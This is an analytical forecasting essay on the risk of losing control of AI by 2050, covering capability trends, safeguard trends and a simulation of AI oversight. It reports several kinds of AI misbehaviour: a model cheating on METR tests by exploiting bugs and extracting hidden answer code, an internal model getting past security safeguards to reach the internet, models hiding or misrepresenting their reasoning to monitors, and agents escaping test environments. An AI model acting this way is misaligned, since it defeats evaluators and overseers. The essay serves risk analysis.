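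In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the seven-month doubling time with more tasks and found that the estimate depended heavily on the starting year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

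The table extends each rate from a 40-hour week in November 2026 to a 2,000-hour working year, which takes between five and six doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (January 2026 estimate) | 196 days | 3.6 times | Late 2029 |
| Since 2023 (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 6.9 times | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 (January 2026 estimate) | 89 days | 17 times | Spring 2028 |
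| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10 times | Summer 2028 |

The growth rates differ almost fivefold, but the dates are less than two years apart. For a projection to 2050, the choice of doubling time matters much less than whether the trend will last and what the horizon does not measure.

LEAP's experts were more cautious about the near future. Their median date for AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. While the survey was still open, a model reached an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours, close to the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

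### How well METR can measure the horizon

The January estimates rest on few long tasks. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but it had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best estimate was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures aren't final.

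When METR switched to a new suite of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

AI agents that cheat on tests are a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Counting a cheat as a success overstates what the model can do without cheating, but counting it as a failure may understate this, because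 the model might have solved the task properly if it had to.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may have much better or worse than an even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an agent with a long horizon can still lack a skill it would need to escape control.

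### Judgement and everyday work

METR's older tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The November update added work that needs more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, may partly explain why models struggle with these tasks. It works best where success is easy to check, and it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics.

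Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths predicted from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

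Some of this gap is expected. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so someone who knows the project may finish the same work in as little as a tenth of the time. Even that would leave a factor of three or four to explain. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if the real-world horizon grew as quickly as the benchmark one, doubling every 3.6 months, real work would lag by about a year and a half.

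Naam's more important claim is that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly. Going from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI reaches a working year in 2030. If each takes a year, it gets there in 2039, and if each takes two years, in 2052, which is after the 2050 target date. These dates are much further apart than the ones that METR's doubling times give.

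However, the company data cover only a few months, and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which could keep the success rate on tasks of a given length flat even as the systems become more capable. A forecaster shouldn't treat the flat success rate as the true rate of progress, but still has good reason to give a lot of weight to slower growth outside benchmarks.

### Epoch's index and the problem of scale

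The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam likens it to a general IQ score for AI, and reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months should therefore mean the index rises by about 17 points a year.

Under this conversion, the same progress is a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve in task length. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Whether AI appears to be improving exponentially or to have slowed down therefore depends partly on the chosen scale.

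A projection needs to connect some score to danger, even if the scale is imperfect. A forecaster who believes that systems become dangerous at a one-month horizon can use the trend to estimate a date. But if the danger depends on judgement that METR's tasks barely test, a longer horizon may be little help in predicting when systems will become dangerous.

Converting one score into another also doesn't create new evidence. Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. This agrees with METR's estimate of a working week, but such conversions use METR's earlier measurements to relate scores to task length.

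### Why the line cannot run to 2050

Even the seven-month trend leads to an absurd task length by 2050, and the newer rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, leads to a far longer one. If the horizon is a working week in November 2026 and grows at the newer rate, it would reach a task that takes 3.5 billion people, each working 2,000 hours a year, nearly nine trillion years.

The measure stops being usable long before 2050. At the faster rate, the horizon passes a 40-year career in early 2030. No individual could complete such a task, so nobody could be timed on it. METR also defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't simply divide among themselves, and it isn't clear that any such task would take thousands of years. A forecaster can use the trend to estimate when AI will reach some level that matters, but the value for 2050 has no useful meaning.

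### When growth runs into limits

The slowdown that Bengio and colleagues consider plausible before 2030 could come from a shortage of data or energy. Some slowdown is likely by 2050 because rapid growth in inputs would be hard to sustain for that long. If the largest data centre drew one gigawatt and its successors doubled in power every year, after twelve years a single site would need more electricity than the world generates today. Growth in chip supply and spending would run into similar limits.

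Progress could continue without such growth, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. But some of those gains may also be temporary. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. If a developer goes from using 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning to using half, no later reallocation could repeat that fiftyfold increase. The computing power used for reinforcement learning could then grow little faster than the developer's total computing power.

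Forecasters can't tell from past data where growth will level off. METR considered fitting a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and later flattens towards a ceiling. It decided against this because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

How much a ceiling on capability reduces the risk depends mostly on its height. If growth stops below the dangerous level, a(y) falls to nearly zero for the years that follow. If it stops above that level, people still have to live with dangerous systems until 2050, and the slowdown does little to reduce the risk beyond giving them more time to adapt.

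### When AI speeds up its own development

Growth could instead accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers examined the company for 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tests. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times and its best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI causes about 80% of the speed-up.

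Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did not think extra computing power explained the change, but economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

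A lasting doubling of the pace would make the projected arrival dates much earlier. The LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away when they gave it. If they expected progress at the old pace, a doubling would produce the same progress in 12 years, by 2038. By 2050, AI would have reached the point that the panel expected in the 2070s, which would raise the chance of AGI by 2050 from 40% to more than 60%. But some of the experts had probably already allowed for acceleration, and a doubling on one company's tests may not apply to the whole field.

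A one-time doubling makes the trend steeper but still exponential. An "intelligence explosion" requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. If each doubling takes only 2% less time, the date is late 2041, and at 1% it is 2056. A few years of noisy data are not enough to distinguish between rates this close. Models also still do badly at judgement tasks, such as choosing what to study, and these may limit how much each improvement speeds up the next.

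Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine reports that most people in the AI safety community still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario had AI completing software tasks several months long by now. The latest measurements put the length at about a week, well behind the scenario, even though the trend has sped up.

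If someone is certain that dangerous capabilities will arrive in 2027, their projection to 2050 is r(2027). New evidence about arrival dates would hardly change that projection, so any disagreement with it would be about what happens after the capabilities arrive.

### Weighing named scenarios

Some organisations describe several possible futures instead of extending a trend. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ in whether automated research brings rapid progress or growth levels off, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. In Plateau, developers have used up the good data on the internet, synthetic data is costly and ineffective, investors lose interest, and agents learn to fool the software that grades them. In Big AI, a few companies sell highly capable agents that still need human oversight.

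In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026. METR's November results contradict this for checkable tasks, but the obstacles that cause the levelling off could still appear later. A plateau also may not last. In one of the two endings, a leading developer makes a final, very large training run, and it works.

Scenarios of this kind have no probabilities attached, so a forecaster has to supply them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

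| Path | Chance of this path | Chance of dangerous capabilities by 2050 | Risk of losing control by 2050 if they arrive | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Continued growth | 50% | 70% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Acceleration | 25% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| Total | | | | 8.75% |

More than half of the risk comes from the acceleration path, which has a one-in-four chance. Acceleration brings dangerous capabilities sooner, and it may also make them harder to handle because developers have less time to test each model before it helps build the next. Multiplying the overall chance of arrival across the three paths (65%) by the average risk (11.25%) gives only 7.3%, which understates the risk because it ignores this connection.

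### From capability to loss of control

The factor r(y) covers everything that has to happen after a capable system exists, including the other two conditions for loss of control, which are a propensity to undermine control and an opportunity to do so. A risk of 10% could come from a 50% chance that some capable system has the propensity, a 40% chance that such a system gets enough access, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. Halving any of these probabilities halves the risk, even if capabilities stay the same.

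A model's willingness to break rules, people's access to it and its deployment can all change independently of the capability trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its time horizon harder to measure, but it is also evidence that the model will break rules to reach a goal. Cheating is still far from resisting human control, and METR thinks the prompts used in a test can affect how often a model cheats. Access can grow even when capabilities hardly do. In the darker ending of Plateau, a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, a company releases a model that anyone can download, and outsiders remove its protections. Automated hacking spreads because far more people can use and modify the system. This is misuse, but wider access would also give a misaligned system more opportunities. Deployment can also lag behind capabilities. Plateau assumes that businesses take years to build AI into complex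 processes, whereas Anthropic already uses its models to develop their successors.

An agent can be dangerous even if it is too unreliable to be useful. A company won't give an important job to an agent that succeeds only 2% of the time. But if an agent had a 2% chance of escaping control on each attempt and made 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. Forecasts based on horizons at 50% or 80% success could therefore place the danger too late. This assumes that nobody notices a failed attempt and shuts the agent down before it can try again.

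## Choosing an assumption about how safeguards improve

To stop an agent after a failed escape attempt, someone has to be monitoring it and have the authority to shut it down. These safeguards could be much stronger or much weaker by 2050, so a projection needs an assumption about them as well as one about capabilities.

### Frozen, improving, responsive or decaying

A forecaster can assume that companies and governments will keep their current safeguards while AI systems become more capable. These safeguards lose some of their effect over time, because a test that exposes deception in today's models may miss it in a later model that detects the test.

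Safeguards could also improve at a set rate, for example by cutting the hazard by 5% every year. This is easy to calculate, but one number then has to represent alignment research, regulation, security and everything else people do about the danger.

If people mostly act after something has gone wrong, safeguards improve in jumps. The risk then depends on whether a serious warning comes before people lose control of AI, and on whether they respond to it.

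Competition could weaken safeguards. A company that fears losing its lead might test a model for two weeks instead of six, or give its agents more access than its staff can monitor. Small declines in each safeguard compound when safeguards are layered. If three independent barriers each fail half the time, a threat gets past all of them 12.5% of the time. Raising each barrier's failure rate to 60% increases that to 21.6%.

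### How much the net rate matters

Suppose that more capable and more widely used AI would raise the hazard at a rate a if safeguards were frozen, and that better safeguards lower it at a rate s. The hazard then changes at the net rate g = a − s. If it starts at h₀ and the change compounds continuously, the cumulative probability over T years is

P = 1 − exp(−h₀ × (exp(gT) − 1) / g).

When g is zero, the sum of the hazards is h₀T. The table starts with a hazard of 0.2% a year at the beginning of 2027 and covers the 24 years to the end of 2050.

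| Net change per year | Yearly hazard at the end of 2050 | Probability by the end of 2030 | Probability by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| −5% | 0.06% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| +5% | 0.66% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| +10% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 18.2% |

The highest probability by 2050 is ten times the lowest, although every row starts from the same hazard. (If the hazard changed in yearly steps instead of continuously, the last figure would be 16.2%.) The probabilities by 2030 barely differ, so we would learn very little about which row is right from a few years without a loss of control.

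Errors in the two directions don't cancel out. Compared with no net change, a 10% yearly rise adds 13.5 percentage points, while a 10% yearly fall removes only 2.9. A forecaster who considers all five rows equally likely should therefore give 7.3% rather than the 4.7% in the middle row.

The same net rate can also result from very different combinations of AI progress and safeguard improvement. A hazard that grows by 5% a year could come from slow AI progress with safeguards that don't improve, or from faster progress that adds 30% a year while improving safeguards subtract 25%. Both give a probability of 8.9% by 2050. But if safeguards stopped improving in the second case, the formula would give a probability above 99.9%. Anyone who quotes a net rate should therefore also give the two rates behind it.

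To model a response to warnings, we can use one rate before a serious AI accident and another after it. Suppose the hazard grows by 5% a year until the accident, and people then react so strongly that it falls by 10% a year. The probability by 2050 is 3.3% if the accident happens at the end of 2031, 7.1% if it happens at the end of 2042, and 8.9% if it never happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, and half that chance of one by 2035. If we give the first two cases a 31% chance each and the last a 38% chance, the overall risk is 6.6%.

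Relying on warnings therefore cuts the risk by only about a quarter in this example, even though the example assumes that people always respond well. In practice, they might fix the wrong problem. For example, an error in critical infrastructure could have little to do with AI systems resisting control. A serious accident would also be evidence that the hazard had been higher than people thought.

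### The gap between capability and control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, gives the race between AI and its safeguards a name and a formula. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the capability–control gap as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

C_AI(t) stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences in a particular deployment at time t. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. C_control(t) covers only prevention, and the analysis treats the ability to survive or recover from a catastrophe as a separate quantity.

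The gap is capability minus control, so by definition it widens whenever capability grows faster than control. This isn't evidence that capability is growing faster. Measuring the gap would require expressing both quantities in the same units, and nobody has a scale that does this. Suppose an index of capability rises from 40 to 60 while an index of control rises from 50 to 65. Capability has gained 20 points and control 15, so the gap has widened by 5. But if each point of control should count twice as much, control has gained 30 and the gap has narrowed by 10. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that converting both indices to a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't solve this problem.

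A single score can also hide an important weakness. Better monitoring of chatbots would raise the total control score but would not reduce the risk from an agent with unrestricted access to a data centre. Sienicki and Sienicki would therefore usually assess each type of failure separately.

Even with a well-measured gap, a forecaster still needs a rule for converting it into a probability of catastrophe, for example that each extra unit doubles the yearly risk, and no existing data can confirm such a rule. Knowing whether the gap is growing isn't enough, because a widening gap could still leave a comfortable margin of safety, and the situation could already be dangerous even if the gap is constant or narrowing.

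Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a control lag, which occurs when consequential changes to AI systems come more often than people can assess and respond to them. If a company gives its agents new tools every month and needs three months to test each change, it will always be running systems that it hasn't fully tested. The lag doesn't prove that control is failing, because old restrictions may cover the new tools, or the company may wait before deploying them. But an outsider could measure the lag in months, which isn't possible with the gap itself.

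### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the most direct estimate of what safeguards could do. It was a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

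For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

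| Risk | Catastrophic outcome by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thus expected sensible measures to cut the danger from misaligned AI by roughly half, or 8 percentage points, and the danger from AI with dangerous capabilities by a little less than half, or 10 points. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that some of the remaining risk comes from competition between companies or countries and from concentrated markets, which protections built into AI models can't easily change.

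These figures don't measure loss of control, since financial losses alone can count as catastrophic and the category of dangerous capabilities includes deliberate misuse. It is also unclear what mitigation the experts had in mind. The researchers described it briefly so that details such as a spending target wouldn't anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They didn't ask which measures would work.

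Most of the largest drops were in the risks that started highest. This could mean that experts consider those risks easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, or only that a risk of 21% has further to fall than one of 8%. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### From 2030 to 2050

Two numbers for 2030 tell a forecaster the difference between two levels of risk, but a projection to 2050 needs to know what happens to that difference afterwards. The misalignment figures show how much this matters. A 17% chance over five years corresponds to a hazard of 3.7% a year. If that continued for 25 years, from the autumn of 2025 to the autumn of 2050, the probability would be 61%. The experts' 9% is compatible with at least three paths:

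| Path with pragmatic mitigation | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation halves the hazard at once, and it stays there | 9% | 38% |
| Mitigation lowers the hazard by 31% every year | 9% | 11% |
| Mitigation halves the hazard until 2030, then stops working | 9% | 57% |

Mitigation might stop working because it was designed for the systems of the 2020s. Filters that prevent a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon would be little use against a system that could do the research itself. On the other hand, some measures take more than five years to have their full effect. Governments need time to train inspectors, for instance, and companies to replace insecure hardware.

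The researchers chose five years because experts could still base their answers on visible trends while allowing for some large changes. Over 25 years, the experts would have had to predict how the world would react to any earlier disasters. If the 17% is right, at least one catastrophe from misaligned AI has a good chance of happening well before 2050, and business as usual seems unlikely to continue after that.

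### Evidence that safeguards are getting stronger

AI companies have recently begun to slow themselves down. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the delay is at least six weeks, and no security incident prompted it. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September in response to an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission.

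A single delay has little effect on a projection to 2050. If the hazard grows by 10% a year, delaying everything by six weeks lowers the probability of losing control by 2050 from 18.2% to 18.0%. The delay could matter more if a company uses the time to improve its safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

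Anthropic has also begun an experiment that addresses control lag. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. This gives its staff some time to look for serious problems in each model before they use it to build the next one, though two weeks may not be long enough to find them.

Automated alignment research could have a larger effect. If AI can do much of the work of making AI safe, safeguards might improve as quickly as capabilities do. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic makes this plausible, but it was in progress on well-specified tests. Much safety work is harder to specify, such as designing new AI evaluations, which models did badly in METR's tests. Researchers would also have to check alignment work from a model that might be misaligned. A forecaster shouldn't assume that faster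 AI research speeds up safety and capabilities equally.

New government rules are harder to interpret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The order describes companies' participation as voluntary, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In October the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

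Other measures are only proposals. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that in September US senators discussed a power to block unsafe releases, but Congress left for its pre-election break without acting. A House bill from July would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. Anthropic supports letting governments ask a court to block a risky model but opposes requiring switches that turn off a whole model. It prefers to disable one agent or cut off one customer. That might be enough for a single misbehaving agent but not if every copy of a model had the same fault.

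### Evidence that safeguards are getting weaker

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people and monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. This safeguard works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources. It reports that some internal models have hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The sources described tests in which the systems were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control.

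The report is second-hand, and it doesn't give the number of models tested or how often this happened. If it's accurate, though, monitoring can get worse even when a company spends as much on it as before. A forecaster who judged safeguards by staff numbers or published policies would miss this.

Companies have also weakened their promises. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training shows that a company can be cautious without a binding pledge. But a voluntary delay depends on who runs the company and how much pressure it is under, and neither can be predicted as far ahead as 2050.

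OpenAI gave some evidence of that pressure when it said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. According to Business Standard, the company wants common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind. The Delphi study makes the same argument in economic terms: a developer that slows down bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

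Most of the encouraging evidence is about effort, such as engineers reassigned or weeks of delay, whereas the discouraging reports about model reasoning are about whether a safeguard works. But those reports come from unnamed insiders, and the new staff and rules have had little time to make a difference. This evidence doesn't settle whether the net rate is positive or negative, so a projection should include both.

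### Will governments restrict releases?

Stronger government action is one of the few parts of this assumption that a panel has forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance of a government restriction on an initial public release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

Those who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

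The institute hadn't counted the US government's order of 12 June against two Anthropic models, which the government later lifted. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. O'Brien reports that OpenAI called this temporary and expected broader availability within weeks. This case is much closer to what the forecasters had in mind, since it affected the initial release and the concern was cybersecurity. It is unclear, though, whether a request that a company agrees to counts as a government restriction. If it does, an event that the median expert gave an even chance of happening by 2030 happened less than three weeks after the survey closed.

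Using the forecast in a projection also requires an estimate of how much a restriction would reduce the hazard. Suppose the hazard would fall by 5% a year if governments restrict releases and grow by 5% a year if they don't. With a 50% chance of each, the risk by 2050 is 5.8%. If the hazard would grow by 5% a year with or without restrictions, the risk is 8.9%.

This type of rule may well have only a small effect, because a ban on public release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, where the model may have access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a broader law. UA.News reports that it would require companies to assess the risks before each new training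 run, before internal use and before commercial release.

### Learning from accidents

Someone who expects safeguards to keep improving can point to aviation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, or by roughly 7% a year. If the annual hazard of losing control of AI started at 0.2% and fell at the same rate, the probability of losing control by 2050 would be 2.3%.

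The aviation figure is a risk per flight, however, while a projection of loss of control uses a hazard per year for the whole world. Passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold over the same period, so expected deaths per year fell only to about a quarter of their earlier level. AI use could grow much faster than air travel did. If the number of risky deployments doubles every two years, the risk from each one has to fall by about 29% a year just to keep the overall hazard constant.

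Engineers often describe this kind of progress with a learning curve, in which the accident rate falls by a fixed fraction each time total experience doubles. With a 20% reduction per doubling, ten doublings bring the rate down to 11% of its original level. AI companies gain experience quickly, but it improves safety only if people learn something from it that still applies to the next system. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so what investigators learn from the wreckage of one crash can be used to fix every aircraft of that type. A lesson about one AI model may not apply to its successor a few months later.

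People in aviation could also learn from accidents because even a terrible crash ends, leaving them able to investigate it and ground other aircraft. After a loss of control of AI, by definition, people have no clear way to regain it. Even if they could recover, a hazard of 0.2% a year would mean an average wait of 500 years for a loss of control, which is too long for anyone to learn by trial and error.

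Nuclear power is a closer comparison because its severe accidents are rare. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US industry founded an institute that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. Operators worldwide set up a similar association after Chernobyl in 1986. Yet three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power, a type of common-cause failure that engineers had known about for decades. The institutions had helped operators learn from earlier accidents but had not ensured that every plant was ready for a different one.

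Both industries also learn from events that fall short of disaster. Pilots report near misses, and nuclear operators study faulty valves and failed backup generators. AI developers could do the same with precursors, which are smaller events that share part of the causal path to loss of control. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of test environments are obvious candidates for study.

This is the best argument for applying the analogy to AI, but it depends on people seeing the precursors. Unlike a faulty valve, a deceptive AI system might hide its faults from inspectors, and training that punishes visible misbehaviour could teach later systems to conceal it. The number of reported incidents would then fall while the hazard stayed the same or rose. A forecaster who uses a learning curve for AI should check whether a decline in incidents comes with better detection.

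### Richer societies and safety spending

The hazard could also fall because people buy more safety as they get richer. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) make this argument, which Thorstad examined.

The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often write the value of a year of life with consumption c as

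u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where ū is a constant and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. Measured in years of consumption, a year of life is then worth

v = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1 / (γ − 1).

If γ is greater than 1, v grows without limit as people get richer, so they are willing to give up a growing share of their income for safety. Suppose a year of life is worth five years of consumption today. With γ = 2, a society four times as rich would value it at 23 years of consumption. With γ = 1, where the formula becomes logarithmic, the figure would rise only to 6.4. With γ below 1, people wouldn't give up a growing share of their income for safety, and a richer society might accept more danger in return for faster growth.

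The key condition is therefore that γ exceeds 1, which makes society more willing to pay for safety. The extra spending must also reduce the hazard faster than new technology raises it. If both conditions hold, the hazard eventually falls after its early rise. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that faster growth can even lower the total risk, because society passes through the dangerous stage more quickly. This can hold under fairly poor policy, but not if policy fails extremely or if rapid growth is itself the main source of danger.

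People get richer slowly, which limits how much rising incomes can increase safety spending by 2050. At 2% growth a year, incomes rise by 61% in 24 years and, with γ = 2, v rises from 5 to 8.7. If safety spending grows in line with both income and v, it is 2.8 times as high by 2050, an increase of about 4.3% a year. Even if every extra 1% of spending cut the hazard by 1%, the hazard would fall only if growing capabilities and wider use pushed it up by less than about 4.3% a year.

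AI might make the world economy grow much faster. If it grew 10% a year, safety spending would rise by about 20% a year by the same calculation. But that growth would come from building more capable AI and using it more widely, which would also raise the hazard. More money can't always improve safety quickly, because training researchers and testing new methods take time.

Thorstad's objection that countries leave the expense to others applies to companies too. People may be willing to pay far more for control over AI in 2050 than they are today, but a company in a close race will not necessarily spend that money. Their willingness to pay would lower the hazard only if governments raised the money or required companies to spend it, early enough to affect the systems that companies build before 2050.

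## Simulating AI development and oversight together

The calculations so far give capabilities and safeguards separate growth rates, but in practice each affects the other. Developers use AI to help monitor AI, so more capable systems can strengthen safeguards. If some of those systems work against oversight, they weaken the safeguards that should have caught them, and their successors may be worse. A forecaster who sets the two rates by hand has to guess which effect will be stronger.

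A simulation calculates this instead. The modeller writes down how each quantity affects the others, and a computer works out the result step by step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that physicists, engineers and economists usually model such feedback loops with differential equations. These equations give each quantity's rate of change based on the current values of all the quantities.

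In 2026 the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a model of this kind, written mainly by David Johnston, to study whether the AI that builds the next generation of AI will mostly cooperate with human oversight. EleutherAI knows of no earlier quantitative model of this race between AI and its overseers.

### Two pools of AI work

The model covers only the work of building new AI. Humans do a fixed amount of this work, and AI does a growing amount. The model divides the AI's work into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Work is uncooperative if a later, better audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce more misbehaviour in successor systems. The model sorts work by task, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

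The uncooperative pool grows in two ways. Leakage happens when people or cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative behaviour, for example because they overlook a flaw in the training process. Self-propagation happens when uncooperative work passes on its traits, either deliberately or because developers reuse much of the old training process for each new model. In the simulation, uncooperative work never accidentally produces cooperative behaviour.

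Humans and cooperative AI respond by building monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data. They first document a type of misbehaviour and later fix it, and only the fixes reduce the uncooperative pool. New, undocumented failures keep appearing, some because larger and more automated systems are harder to check, and others because uncooperative AI puts effort into avoiding detection. A larger uncooperative pool therefore weakens monitoring, which lets the pool grow further.

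### The equations

Let U be the uncooperative share of AI work and C = 1 − U the cooperative share. H is the amount of human work for each unit of AI work. Before anyone catches it, the flow of new uncooperative work is

W = k(C + H) + rU,

where k is the leakage rate and r is the strength of self-propagation compared with that of cooperative work. If X is the fraction of misbehaviour that people have fixed, the uncooperative share changes at the rate

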